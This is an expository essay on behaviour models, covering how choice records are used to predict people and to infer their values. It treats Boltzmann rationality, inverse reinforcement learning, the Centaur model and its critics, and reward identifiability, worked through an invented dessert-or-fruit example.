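# Modelling what people tend to do, and what it reveals about what they value

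## Choices, tendencies and values

A behaviour model is any model that predicts a person's actions, whether or not it assigns the person a goal. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists fit such models to records of choices, such as what a shopper buys or which of two chatbot answers a user prefers. Some of these models only predict choices, while others also use them as evidence of the person's goal. Companies or governments then use the inferred goal to make decisions on the person's behalf, such as which posts to show or whether to enrol new employees in a pension plan.

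We can therefore use the same record of a person's choices to ask what they will do next and what they value. Often one answer is enough for both questions. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, where nobody has reason to doubt that the choice shows what the child prefers. But the answers can differ. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right, but it may still miss what they value.

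Beshears and colleagues use the term *revealed preferences* for the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and *normative preferences* for the person's actual interests. They report on four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after hire. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the share was 86% to 96%. A model whose only input is the default will forecast enrolment well, yet it is hard to believe that the default changed how much the employees cared about their old age.

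The same gap appears in the training of language models, where developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a numerical score to the comparisons. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats such comparisons as evidence about values but not a substitute for them, since choices in one context don't show everything people care about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the deeper assumption that preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing those values, so a single number per outcome can leave out part of what matters.

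### States, actions and planners

Suppose a person has just finished dinner, with a dessert on the table and fruit in the kitchen. The *state* is the situation in enough detail to determine what can happen next, including the hour, the food within reach and how hungry the person is. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as taking the dessert. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes what the person tends to do. For example, it might give a probability of 0.7 to taking the dessert after dinner.

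A *reward function* gives outcomes or actions a numerical score that represents what the person wants. For a single choice, economists usually call the score the action's *utility*, written U(a). A *Markov decision process* consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state, so if yesterday's dessert affects today's appetite, the modeller has to include it in today's state.

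A *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function (what a person is after) into a policy (what they do). In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A flawless planner returns the best policy for R, and a forgetful or impulsive one returns a different policy. An observer who watches the *demonstrator*, the person or simulated agent whose choices are recorded, can learn at most π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of π rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about p. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which goes back to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, makes such an assumption to infer a reward function.

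### The noisily optimal rule

The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In symbols,

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a)),

where P(a) is the probability of action a and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities one computes the exponential for every available action and divides each by their sum. Researchers call a person who follows this rule *noisily optimal* or *Boltzmann-rational*, after a formula in statistical mechanics. With only two options the rule reduces to

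ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (U(a) − U(b)).

The left side is the *log-odds* of a over b. It is zero when the person picks each half the time and positive when they pick a more often than b.

The parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If one option is better by 1 unit of utility, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this approaches 100% as β grows without limit. Choices in one fixed situation determine only the product of β and the difference in utility, so the modeller has to fix β to infer that difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the common formula without an explicit β is equivalent to setting β to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard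 approach, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer, which gives less weight to answers that a bias has probably distorted.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one argument for the exponential rule, starting from a person who settles for "good enough". Suppose the person's average reward falls short of the best available by ε. A modeller who wants to assume nothing else can use the most spread-out choice probabilities with that shortfall (those with the greatest entropy). These follow the exponential rule, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. When the shortfall is near zero, β is very large. As the shortfall approaches its maximum, β approaches minus infinity, which describes a person who reliably picks the worst option.

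The rule can also make implausible predictions. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it is an instance of Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on the other options available. Suppose a person chooses dessert over fruit seven times out of ten, and the host adds a second dessert just as good as the first. The rule then gives the two desserts and the fruit probabilities in the ratio 7:7:3, so the share of fruit drops from 30% to 18%. But someone who simply feels like fruit on three evenings in ten would presumably still eat it then.

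The rule's more important property for inferring values is that, as long as β is positive, noise can push the shares of two options towards fifty-fifty but can never make the worse option the more frequent choice. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes that what a person chooses most is what they value most, and will count a systematic bias, an error that recurs in the same direction, as a preference in the inferred utility.

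### Dessert or fruit: an invented example

The following numbers are invented. Over 100 evenings the person in the scene above takes the dessert 70 times and fetches the fruit 30 times. With β = 1, the noisily optimal reading is

U(dessert) − U(fruit) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85,

so dessert leads by 0.85. Other assumptions about the noise change the size of the lead. With β = 2 it is 0.42. The survey of human feedback describes a variant in which the person follows the rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, and that variant gives 0.96. Dessert stays ahead in each case.

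Now suppose that food within reach exerts a pull of 1.5. The dessert is within reach and the fruit is not, so the pull adds 1.5 to the dessert's score at the moment of choice without being any part of what the person values. The equation becomes

U(dessert) + 1.5 − U(fruit) = 0.85,

and U(dessert) − U(fruit) = −0.65. Fruit now leads by 0.65. Put back into the rule, both models predict dessert on 70% of evenings. They would do so after ten thousand evenings as well, because more data from the same table only makes the 70% more precise.

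Placing a snack closer to people can make them more likely to eat it. In *Effect of snack-food proximity on intake in general population samples*, Hunter, Hollands and colleagues (2018) placed a bowl of M&Ms either 20 or 70 centimetres from people who believed they were taking a break. In the larger of two experiments, with 246 participants, 70.7% took some when the bowl was near and 57.7% when it was far. The smaller experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. In *Impact of proximity of healthier versus less healthy foods on intake*, Hunter, Hollands and colleagues (2019) set out raisins as well. Nearness again raised the share who ate M&Ms, from 55.6% to 68.3%, but had no reliable effect on the share who ate raisins.

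The 13-point difference in the larger 2018 experiment is about 0.57 in log-odds. The comparison with the dinner table is loose, since the experiment's participants were deciding whether to take any chocolate at all. A pull of 0.57 would leave dessert ahead by 0.28. The inferred ranking reverses only if the pull exceeds 0.85, and the size of the pull can't be determined from the 100 evenings.

A second record can help distinguish the two models. Suppose the same person picks dessert 34 times in 100 when ordering a day ahead, so the log-odds are ln(0.34 / 0.66) = −0.66. No food is within reach when the person orders, so the pull should be absent. The pull model then puts fruit ahead by 0.65 and predicts dessert in 34% of orders, which matches the record. The model without a pull still predicts 70%, which is too high by nearly eight standard errors. If the pull accounts for the whole difference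 between the two records, it is 0.85 + 0.66 = 1.51, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 from sampling error alone.

### Tastes that differ between two moments

To conclude that the person values fruit and that the desserts are lapses, we must also assume that their tastes were the same when ordering and when eating.

In the real study closest to the example, *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later, they gave each person an unannounced chance to change their choice. About 50% had chosen the healthy snack in advance, and about 20% chose it on the day, a fall of 1.39 in log-odds. Read and van Leeuwen attributed this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure.

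*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reproduces the same percentages with people who neither give in to temptation nor make mistakes. On the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units, and an 80% chance of finding the unhealthy snack better by 1. Someone who does not yet know which it will be should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one is worse on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If 38% of people do not know in advance and 62% do, about 50% order the healthy snack ahead of time (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2), and 20% choose it on the day.

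The same construction applies to the invented diner. Suppose dessert is better by 1 on 70% of evenings and fruit is better by 5 on the other 30%, and that on 51% of days the diner does not yet know which kind of evening is coming. There are then three models to consider.

| Invented model | What the person values | Dessert at the table | Dessert ordered a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | Dessert, by 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
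| Pull of 1.5 | Fruit, by 0.65 | 70% | 34% |
| Changing tastes, no pull | Dessert on 70% of evenings, fruit on 30% | 70% | 34% |

The pull model and the changing-tastes model match both records equally well, but they have opposite implications for whether to hold the diner to the advance order. Doing so would mean 36 fewer desserts in 100 evenings. Each missing dessert is a gain of 0.65 for the diner if the pull model is true, but a loss of 1 if tastes change.

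Strack and Taubinsky's theorem shows that the difficulty is general. For a choice between two options, a consistent person with correct expectations can be ruled out only if the person ranks fruit first in advance and then ranks dessert first every time at the table. They know of no study of this design with so stark a reversal. In the version that the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky also show that inconsistency can be detected by having people put a price on the options. A researcher could ask the diner, both in advance and at the table, how much money, payable in some distant month, dessert instead of fruit would be worth. If the distant money matters equally to the diner both times, a consistent diner's advance price equals the average of the prices at the table, and a persistent gap reveals inconsistency.

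Even proof that a person's choices are inconsistent over time would not show which choice reflects what they value. VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein found that lunches ordered further ahead contained fewer calories. But circumstances also affect advance choices. Read and van Leeuwen found that people who ordered while hungry chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just had lunch. Changes of mind are also common. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) delivered groceries to 389 customers in Chicago and Los Angeles. When the food they had ordered a week earlier arrived, 46% exchanged at least one item, and the revised baskets held less fruit and fewer vegetables.

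Sadoff and colleagues then estimated what these exchanges were worth to the people who made them. The median customer who exchanged items lost about 5% according to the utilities fitted to advance choices, but gained about as much according to those fitted to choices at the door. Economists usually favour the advance choices, a practice that Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition". Customers' own willingness to commit did not settle which choices to favour. When offered the chance to fix their order in advance, 53% accepted, but those who had earlier exchanged items accepted less often (44%) than those who had not (60%). Treating the pull of food within reach as a mistake is therefore a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what counts as a mistake or a value that observation alone cannot supply.

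The modeller naturally starts by deciding what to predict and fitting a policy that contains no goal. The modeller then infers a reward function by assuming that choices are nearly optimal, and revises that assumption to account for known biases, false beliefs, learning, and biases estimated from data. The next step is to find out what can be determined from behaviour even in principle, and how badly a wrong behaviour model distorts the inferred reward. Only then does the modeller have a basis for acting on the model, as recommendation systems do for millions of people at once, and for deciding what to say about anyone's values.

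## Predicting what a person will do without inferring a goal

The most direct way to predict a person's choices is to record what they do in each situation and fit a policy to the record, without a reward function. Computer scientists call this *imitation learning*. Its basic form, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input, the action the person took is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

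The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which some papers call cross-entropy:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the N recorded choices and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the person actually took in that state. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. For the invented diner, the best-fitting policy at the table is simply "dessert with probability 0.7", which scores 0.61. Tossing a coin scores ln 2, or 0.69. The gap is small because the diner's choice varies from evening to evening, and no policy that sees only the table can beat 0.61 in the long run.

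With a single state, the modeller only needs to count choices. For a driver or a cook, hardly any state comes up twice, so the modeller needs a network that treats similar states alike, and enough data to train it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a lengthy process of collecting data, cleaning it and choosing features, after which the policy may still not transfer to another environment. This is because the formula sums only over the states in the record. The data don't directly constrain the policy in other states, so its predictions there depend on the network and features the modeller chose. The table policy scores 0.92 on the diner's orders a day ahead, of which only 34% were for dessert. That is worse than the coin, whereas a policy fitted to those orders would score 0.64.

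The modeller can fix this by recording people in more kinds of situation. When the goal is already known, as in a game with a score, it is easier to supply the goal and learn from the person only how they pursue it.

### Carrying a person's habits forward

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person has taken A on each of the last four days. The noisily optimal rule still predicts B for the fifth day, because once the reward and β are fixed, the previous four days don't affect the probabilities. In longer sequences of actions too, once we know the present state, a person's past actions don't change the rule's prediction of the next one. Real people are more consistent than that, whether from habit, muscle memory or limited attention.

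The *Boltzmann policy distribution* applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions or paths. Before seeing the person do anything, the modeller gives each policy π the weight

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward one should expect from following π, with later rewards discounted. Each observed action then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a policy gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to that action. The forecast for the next action is the average over all policies, using the current weights.

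Suppose, for example, that there are only two candidate policies, one that takes route B on 95% of days and one that takes route A on 95% of days. The first has better returns, which give it nine times the weight of the second. The forecast for route A starts at 14%, rises to 66% after the person takes A once, and reaches 93% after they take it again. The forecast from a noisily optimal model that started at 14% would stay at 14%.

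Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the state and a vector of random numbers (1,000 of them in their main experiments). Each draw of the vector produces a different policy. Training pushes the policies towards high reward but penalises them for drifting from a starting distribution, which keeps them varied. The starting distribution builds in the assumption of consistency by favouring policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. The researchers then draw 50,000 policies, play one episode with each, and train a sequence model on the results to predict every action from the ones before it. Because each policy has stable habits, the sequence model learns to use early actions to predict later ones.

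They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The episodes lasted about three minutes and used the game's own reward.

| Model | Human games used in training | Uses the player's earlier moves | Prediction of real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | A separate set of recorded games | No | Good |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | None | Yes | Nearly as good |
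| Behaviour cloning from scratch during the episode | None | Yes | Generally worse than both |
| Noisily optimal | None | No | No better than random |

In the bottom row, most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the noisily optimal model looked better, though still worse than behaviour cloning and the policy distribution. The policy distribution predicted the right move slightly less often than behaviour cloning did. A version of their method without any reward information had seemed to rival the others, but the same check showed that it was mostly predicting "stay".

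Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train a software partner for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the noisily optimal model on all three kitchen layouts, and came close to those trained with a policy cloned from human games. The test teammate was also a policy cloned from human games, though different ones, so the evidence about real people is indirect. Giving the partner a memory of its teammate's earlier moves made little difference, which suggests that it gained more from training with varied players than from adapting to one.

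### A language model fitted to 160 experiments

The policy distribution can be computed only if the reward is known in advance. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, do without the reward and use far more human data. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and counted only errors in predicting the human responses.

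Centaur is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, in which the state is the transcript so far. Since the transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, the model can adapt to that person's habits as the session goes on. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a participant's behaviour in one experiment from their behaviour in another.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments outside the training data. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), so lower is better.

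| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

With an NLL of 0.44, Centaur assigned the participants' actual choices an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The rows can't be compared with one another because some experiments offer more options, which makes choices harder to predict.

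The altered tasks also differ in how far they are from the training data. In the planning task, magic carpets replaced spaceships. Psych-101 had experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning is a more demanding test because Binz and colleagues deliberately kept it out of the training data, and fine-tuning still helped there.

It is less clear what Centaur bases its predictions on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it did best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies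 on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate. Centaur predicted better with the original transcripts, so it also makes some use of the other information in them.

A model used only for forecasting can reasonably rely on a person's tendency to repeat what they did before, as the Boltzmann policy distribution is designed to do. But forecasters often want to know what people will do after the rules change. A model that predicts almost as well without being given the rules may not respond to the change as people would.

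### Letting the model make its own choices

All the scores so far come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real history up to that point. Simulation is harder because the model has to generate each choice from its own earlier choices and their outcomes.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a critique from Sebastian Musslick's research group, show how a model can pass one test and fail the other. In a *reversal task*, one of two slot machines pays out more often until, without warning, the odds swap. Imagine a participant who picks the first machine 55 times, notices the swap, and picks the second machine 45 times. A model that just repeats the last choice with probability 0.99 is wrong about a single choice and scores an excellent NLL of 0.06. When it plays by itself, its switches have nothing to do with the payouts, and in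 37% of games it never switches at all. (The numbers are invented, but Namazova and colleagues fitted a repetition model of this kind and found the same pattern.)

They then ran Centaur both ways on three tasks. For the reversal task, they used choices from a simple learning model instead of from people. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but adapted less clearly to the swap than Llama when it played alone. In some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end.

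The next task, the *horizon task*, was among Centaur's training experiments. Participants make four forced plays on two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People with six free choices explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted the human choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more when it had six choices.

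In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test. A specialised model with four parameters predicted and simulated people's behaviour better than Centaur did. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by dropping correct ones.

Binz and colleagues had obtained better results in their own simulations. On the horizon task, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people 52.78, which the team counted as equivalent because the difference was reliably within three points. Different patterns of choices can produce similar averages, so this result does not contradict the critique. But the team also reports that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people do, which is hard to reconcile with the missing horizon effect.

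### Whether prediction explains anything

Other critics would object to Centaur even if its simulations were perfect. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far too many digits for a human and respond with superhuman speed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of cognition must rule something out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could fit such data as easily as real data. They call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

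Marcel Binz largely conceded the point in July 2025, before Namazova and colleagues published their tests. He told The New York Times that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories.

The original paper includes an example of what he had in mind, an experiment in which people chose between two products using the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers had a simple model in which people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. When they replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert, the simple model fitted the choices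 as well as Centaur did, and was still easy to understand. So a model that doesn't explain people's choices can still help researchers find the ones their theory gets wrong.

The critics' point also matters for inferring values, since that requires an assumption about the planner and Centaur supplies none.

### Does playing well go with predicting people?

*S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) tested on 24 cognitive tasks whether any capable system can stand in for a person, without the need for human data. Most of the systems were small models that pick from a list of options in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. Hou compared them with general language models and Minitaur, a small version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters. Three of the tasks measure both how well a model predicts people and how well it does the task on its own. In one of these, Mouselab, participants pay to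 uncover information about several routes before taking one.

| Task | Model | NLL on human choices | Result when playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Random choice | 1.386 | 25.0% correct |
| Card sorting | Nox, a decision model | 1.552 | 32.1% correct |
| Card sorting | Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% correct |
| Card sorting | Specialised model fitted to people | 0.840 | 48.9% correct |
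| Horizon | Random choice | 0.693 | 50.0 points |
| Horizon | Nox | 0.408 | 56.2 points |
| Horizon | Minitaur | 0.409 | 53.9 points |
| Horizon | Specialised model fitted to people | 0.400 | 54.6 points |
| Mouselab | Random choice | 1.634 | 7.01 points |
| Mouselab | Nox | 1.619 | 3.77 points |
| Mouselab | Qwen, a general language model | 2.464 | 17.40 points |
| Mouselab | Minitaur | 2.125 | 0.00 points |

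Random choice is the natural baseline, with an NLL of ln 2 = 0.693 for two options and ln 4 = 1.386 for four. A model can do worse than this even when its guesses are mostly right, because confident errors raise the NLL sharply. For example, a model that always puts 97% on one of two options and is right 80% of the time scores 0.73. If a model gives zero probability to something a person then does, its average NLL becomes infinite. This happened on five of nine prediction tasks to Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. An infinite score in Hou's results can therefore be due more to rounding than to poor prediction. For card sorting and the horizon task, the scoring adds a tiny constant to each probability, so a zero there raises the score a lot but leaves it finite.

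In card sorting, Nox played best of the seven open models but predicted people worse than random choice would, while Minitaur predicted them best. This contrast depends partly on how a model's probabilities become actions. When Hou made every model take its most probable option, Minitaur also played best, with 34.3% correct, while Nox still played better than chance but predicted people worse than chance. Minitaur's lead in prediction is tiny compared with that of the specialised model, which Hou fitted to 300 other participants.

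On the horizon task the two abilities went together, and Nox came first in both. But the prediction scores come from six participants, so the 0.001 difference between Nox and Minitaur isn't meaningful. Minitaur had also trained on other people from the same experiment. Binz and colleagues reported a human average less than three points above the 50.0 that random play earns in Hou's version, so their three-point margin looks wide.

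A model can also get good scores despite the failure that Namazova and colleagues found. People picked the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six free choices ahead instead of one. Given the same histories, the eight models Hou compared predicted changes of −0.5 to 2.6 points. A model can thus predict most choices in an experiment correctly and miss the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

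The split between playing well and predicting people appears clearest in Mouselab, where Qwen earned the most and predicted people badly, but the two results come from different games. Hou's models could uncover information for free when they played alone, while the human participants had to pay for it. Qwen uncovered nearly everything, which is sensible when information is free but a poor description of people who pay for it. Minitaur stopped at once in every episode, possibly because "stop" was the first option on the list.

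A model that performs a task well therefore still needs to be checked against human choices, and the check should cover the effects that matter for the intended use as well as the average score.

### What a behaviour model is enough for

A policy that accurately maps situations to actions is enough for forecasting, as long as the future resembles the recorded data. A pension provider can predict how many employees will enrol under the present default without a theory of what they value, and a platform can use a model of its users to predict clicks without one too.

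Simulating people requires more from a model than this, but the model still doesn't have to infer a goal. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each, and developed theories from the results. The theories were then checked against ten human experiments that the agents had not seen. The paper reports that theories from simulated data can carry over to people, but checking them against people is essential. *CogGym* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with human answers in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. On the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in average human answers, while answers from half the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The choice of language model matters too. *Post-training makes large language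 models less human-like* (2026) argues that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes its behaviour less like that of humans.

Predicting what a person will do without inferring a goal also works for coordination, as the Overcooked partners show. To avoid a collision in a small kitchen, a partner needs to know which way the other player usually goes, not whether that way is best.

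Predicting a person's choices is not enough to improve on them. Suppose a kitchen assistant must decide what to serve the invented diner, using a policy that gives the exact probability of each of the diner's choices. If it copies the policy, it serves dessert on 70% of evenings and repeats the diner's mistakes as often as the diner makes them. If it always serves the more frequent choice, it serves dessert every evening. That is the best plan if the diner values dessert more and the worst if the diner values fruit more, but the policy doesn't show which is true.

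The Overcooked partners could aim for a higher score because Laidlaw and Dragan had supplied that goal. For most of what people do, nobody can supply the goal, so the modeller has to infer it. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred goal is right. In one gridworld experiment, a model predicted behaviour well but inferred a useless reward. Laidlaw and Dragan also warn, based on their results, that if the noisily optimal rule cannot account for what people do when their goal is known, it will not recover the right goal from behaviour alone.

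## Inferring a goal on the assumption that choices are nearly optimal

If someone moves the fruit from the kitchen to the table, a policy fitted to the invented diner's evenings has no data for the new layout. A reward function may still apply, because the diner presumably likes fruit as much as before and just no longer has to walk to get it. The modeller can combine the old reward with the new layout to work out what the diner will do. Lecturers at McGill University (2024) also prefer rewards because, in tasks that need planning, the reward function is often much more compact than the best policy. For example, a driver's reward function might be "get home quickly and hit nothing", but the matching policy has to specify what to do in every traffic situation.

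A reward function can also let a system do better than the person it learned from. Under the noisily optimal rule, some of the person's choices are mistakes, which the system can avoid. The system may also have options that the person lacks. Both benefits depend on how fully the person's choices determine the reward.

### From flawless experts to noisy ones

The problem first arose in control engineering, where Kalman asked in 1964 what objective a given controller optimises and solved the case with a single input. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the problem to Markov decision processes. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the full set of reward functions that would make it so. That set is always large, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

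Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem for people who only want a system to perform as well as an expert. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be the time spent in each lane and the number of collisions. If the system's average features match the expert's, both earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without ever finding that function, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the expert values.

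Many policies can match the same features, and real people are so inconsistent that no informative reward makes all their actions optimal. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues addressed both problems with *maximum-entropy IRL*, which uses the most spread-out probability distribution over paths that matches the observed features. When the outcome of each action is certain, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In 2010, Ziebart extended the method to settings where chance affects what happens next.

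### The rule for a sequence of choices

When an action also affects later choices, the noisily optimal rule becomes

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The *Bellman equation* defines Q in terms of itself:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the person's best next action.

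Suppose the diner likes dessert and fruit equally, at 2 units each, the walk to the kitchen has a reward of −0.65, and γ is 0.9. Taking the dessert ends the evening at once, so its Q is 2. Walking to the kitchen has a Q of −0.65 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.15. The difference is 0.85, so with β = 1 the diner takes the dessert on 70% of evenings, as in the original record. In the single-choice model, that 0.85 meant the diner preferred dessert, but here it comes entirely from the walk and the delay.

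With this reward, the modeller can predict that the diner will choose each food half the time once both are on the table. In the old layout, the diner's own choices give an average reward of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.15 = 1.75 an evening, and an assistant that always serves the dessert would raise it to 2. This is an improvement only if the diner chose by mistake on the 30 fruit evenings, as the rule assumes.

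There is something odd about a person who expects to act optimally later but makes errors now. The *maximum causal entropy* model, which grew out of Ziebart's work, avoids this. It describes a person who maximises

the expected sum of γ^t × (R + α × H),

where t counts the steps, H is the entropy of the person's choice probabilities at that step, and α sets how much the entropy counts. A person like this favours situations with many acceptable options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the model with a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss.

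The two models can make different predictions about which action is more common. If the kitchen holds three equally good fruits, the noisily optimal rule still predicts dessert on 70% of evenings. With α = 1, the causal entropy model adds ln 3 to the value of being in the kitchen. This raises the walk's value to 2.14, so the model predicts that the diner will walk to the kitchen on 53% of evenings, even though dessert is still the better choice by the original reward.

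### Fitting the reward

To fit a reward, the modeller gives it some adjustable numbers, such as scores for the dessert, the fruit and the walk. For any guess at these numbers, a computer finds Q by setting it to zero everywhere and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. The exponential rule turns Q into a policy, whose error is its negative log-likelihood on the recorded choices. The computer then changes the numbers to reduce the error and solves for Q again. The numbers with the lowest error are the *maximum-likelihood* estimate.

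A Bayesian modeller considers several candidate rewards and updates their probabilities after each choice. For example, suppose an alternative to the reward above makes fruit worth 3. The walk's Q is then 2.05, and the alternative predicts dessert on 49% of evenings. If the two rewards start out equally probable, seven desserts in ten evenings make the original 2.5 times as probable as the alternative. After 70 desserts in 100 evenings, it is about 10,000 times as probable.

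A close fit doesn't show that the person is nearly optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some probability is noisily optimal for some reward function. A model whose reward can take any form can therefore fit any such policy, however foolish. Data from one setting can be evidence against the model only if the modeller has restricted the reward in advance, for instance by letting it depend on the food and the walk but not on the day of the week.

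### What stays open when the assumption is true

Now grant the assumption, along with unlimited data. Some differences between rewards still leave no trace in the choices.

Scale is the simplest case. Single choices determine only β times the utility gap, so a gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 2 with β = 1. The same is true of sequences, because doubling every reward doubles every Q. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An assistant that serves one person can therefore ignore the scale. But scale matters when two diners want the last dessert, because a diner with strong tastes and noisy choices could leave the same record as one with weak tastes and steady choices.

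In *potential shaping*, the modeller picks any number Φ(s) for each state and adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. It also leaves the noisily optimal choice probabilities unchanged, because it lowers the Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

Setting Φ to 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere changes the diner's rewards as follows.

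| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating the dessert | 2 | 2 |
| Walking to the kitchen | −0.65 | −0.65 + 0.9 = 0.25 |
| Eating the fruit there | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Q of walking to the kitchen | −0.65 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.15 | 0.25 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.15 |

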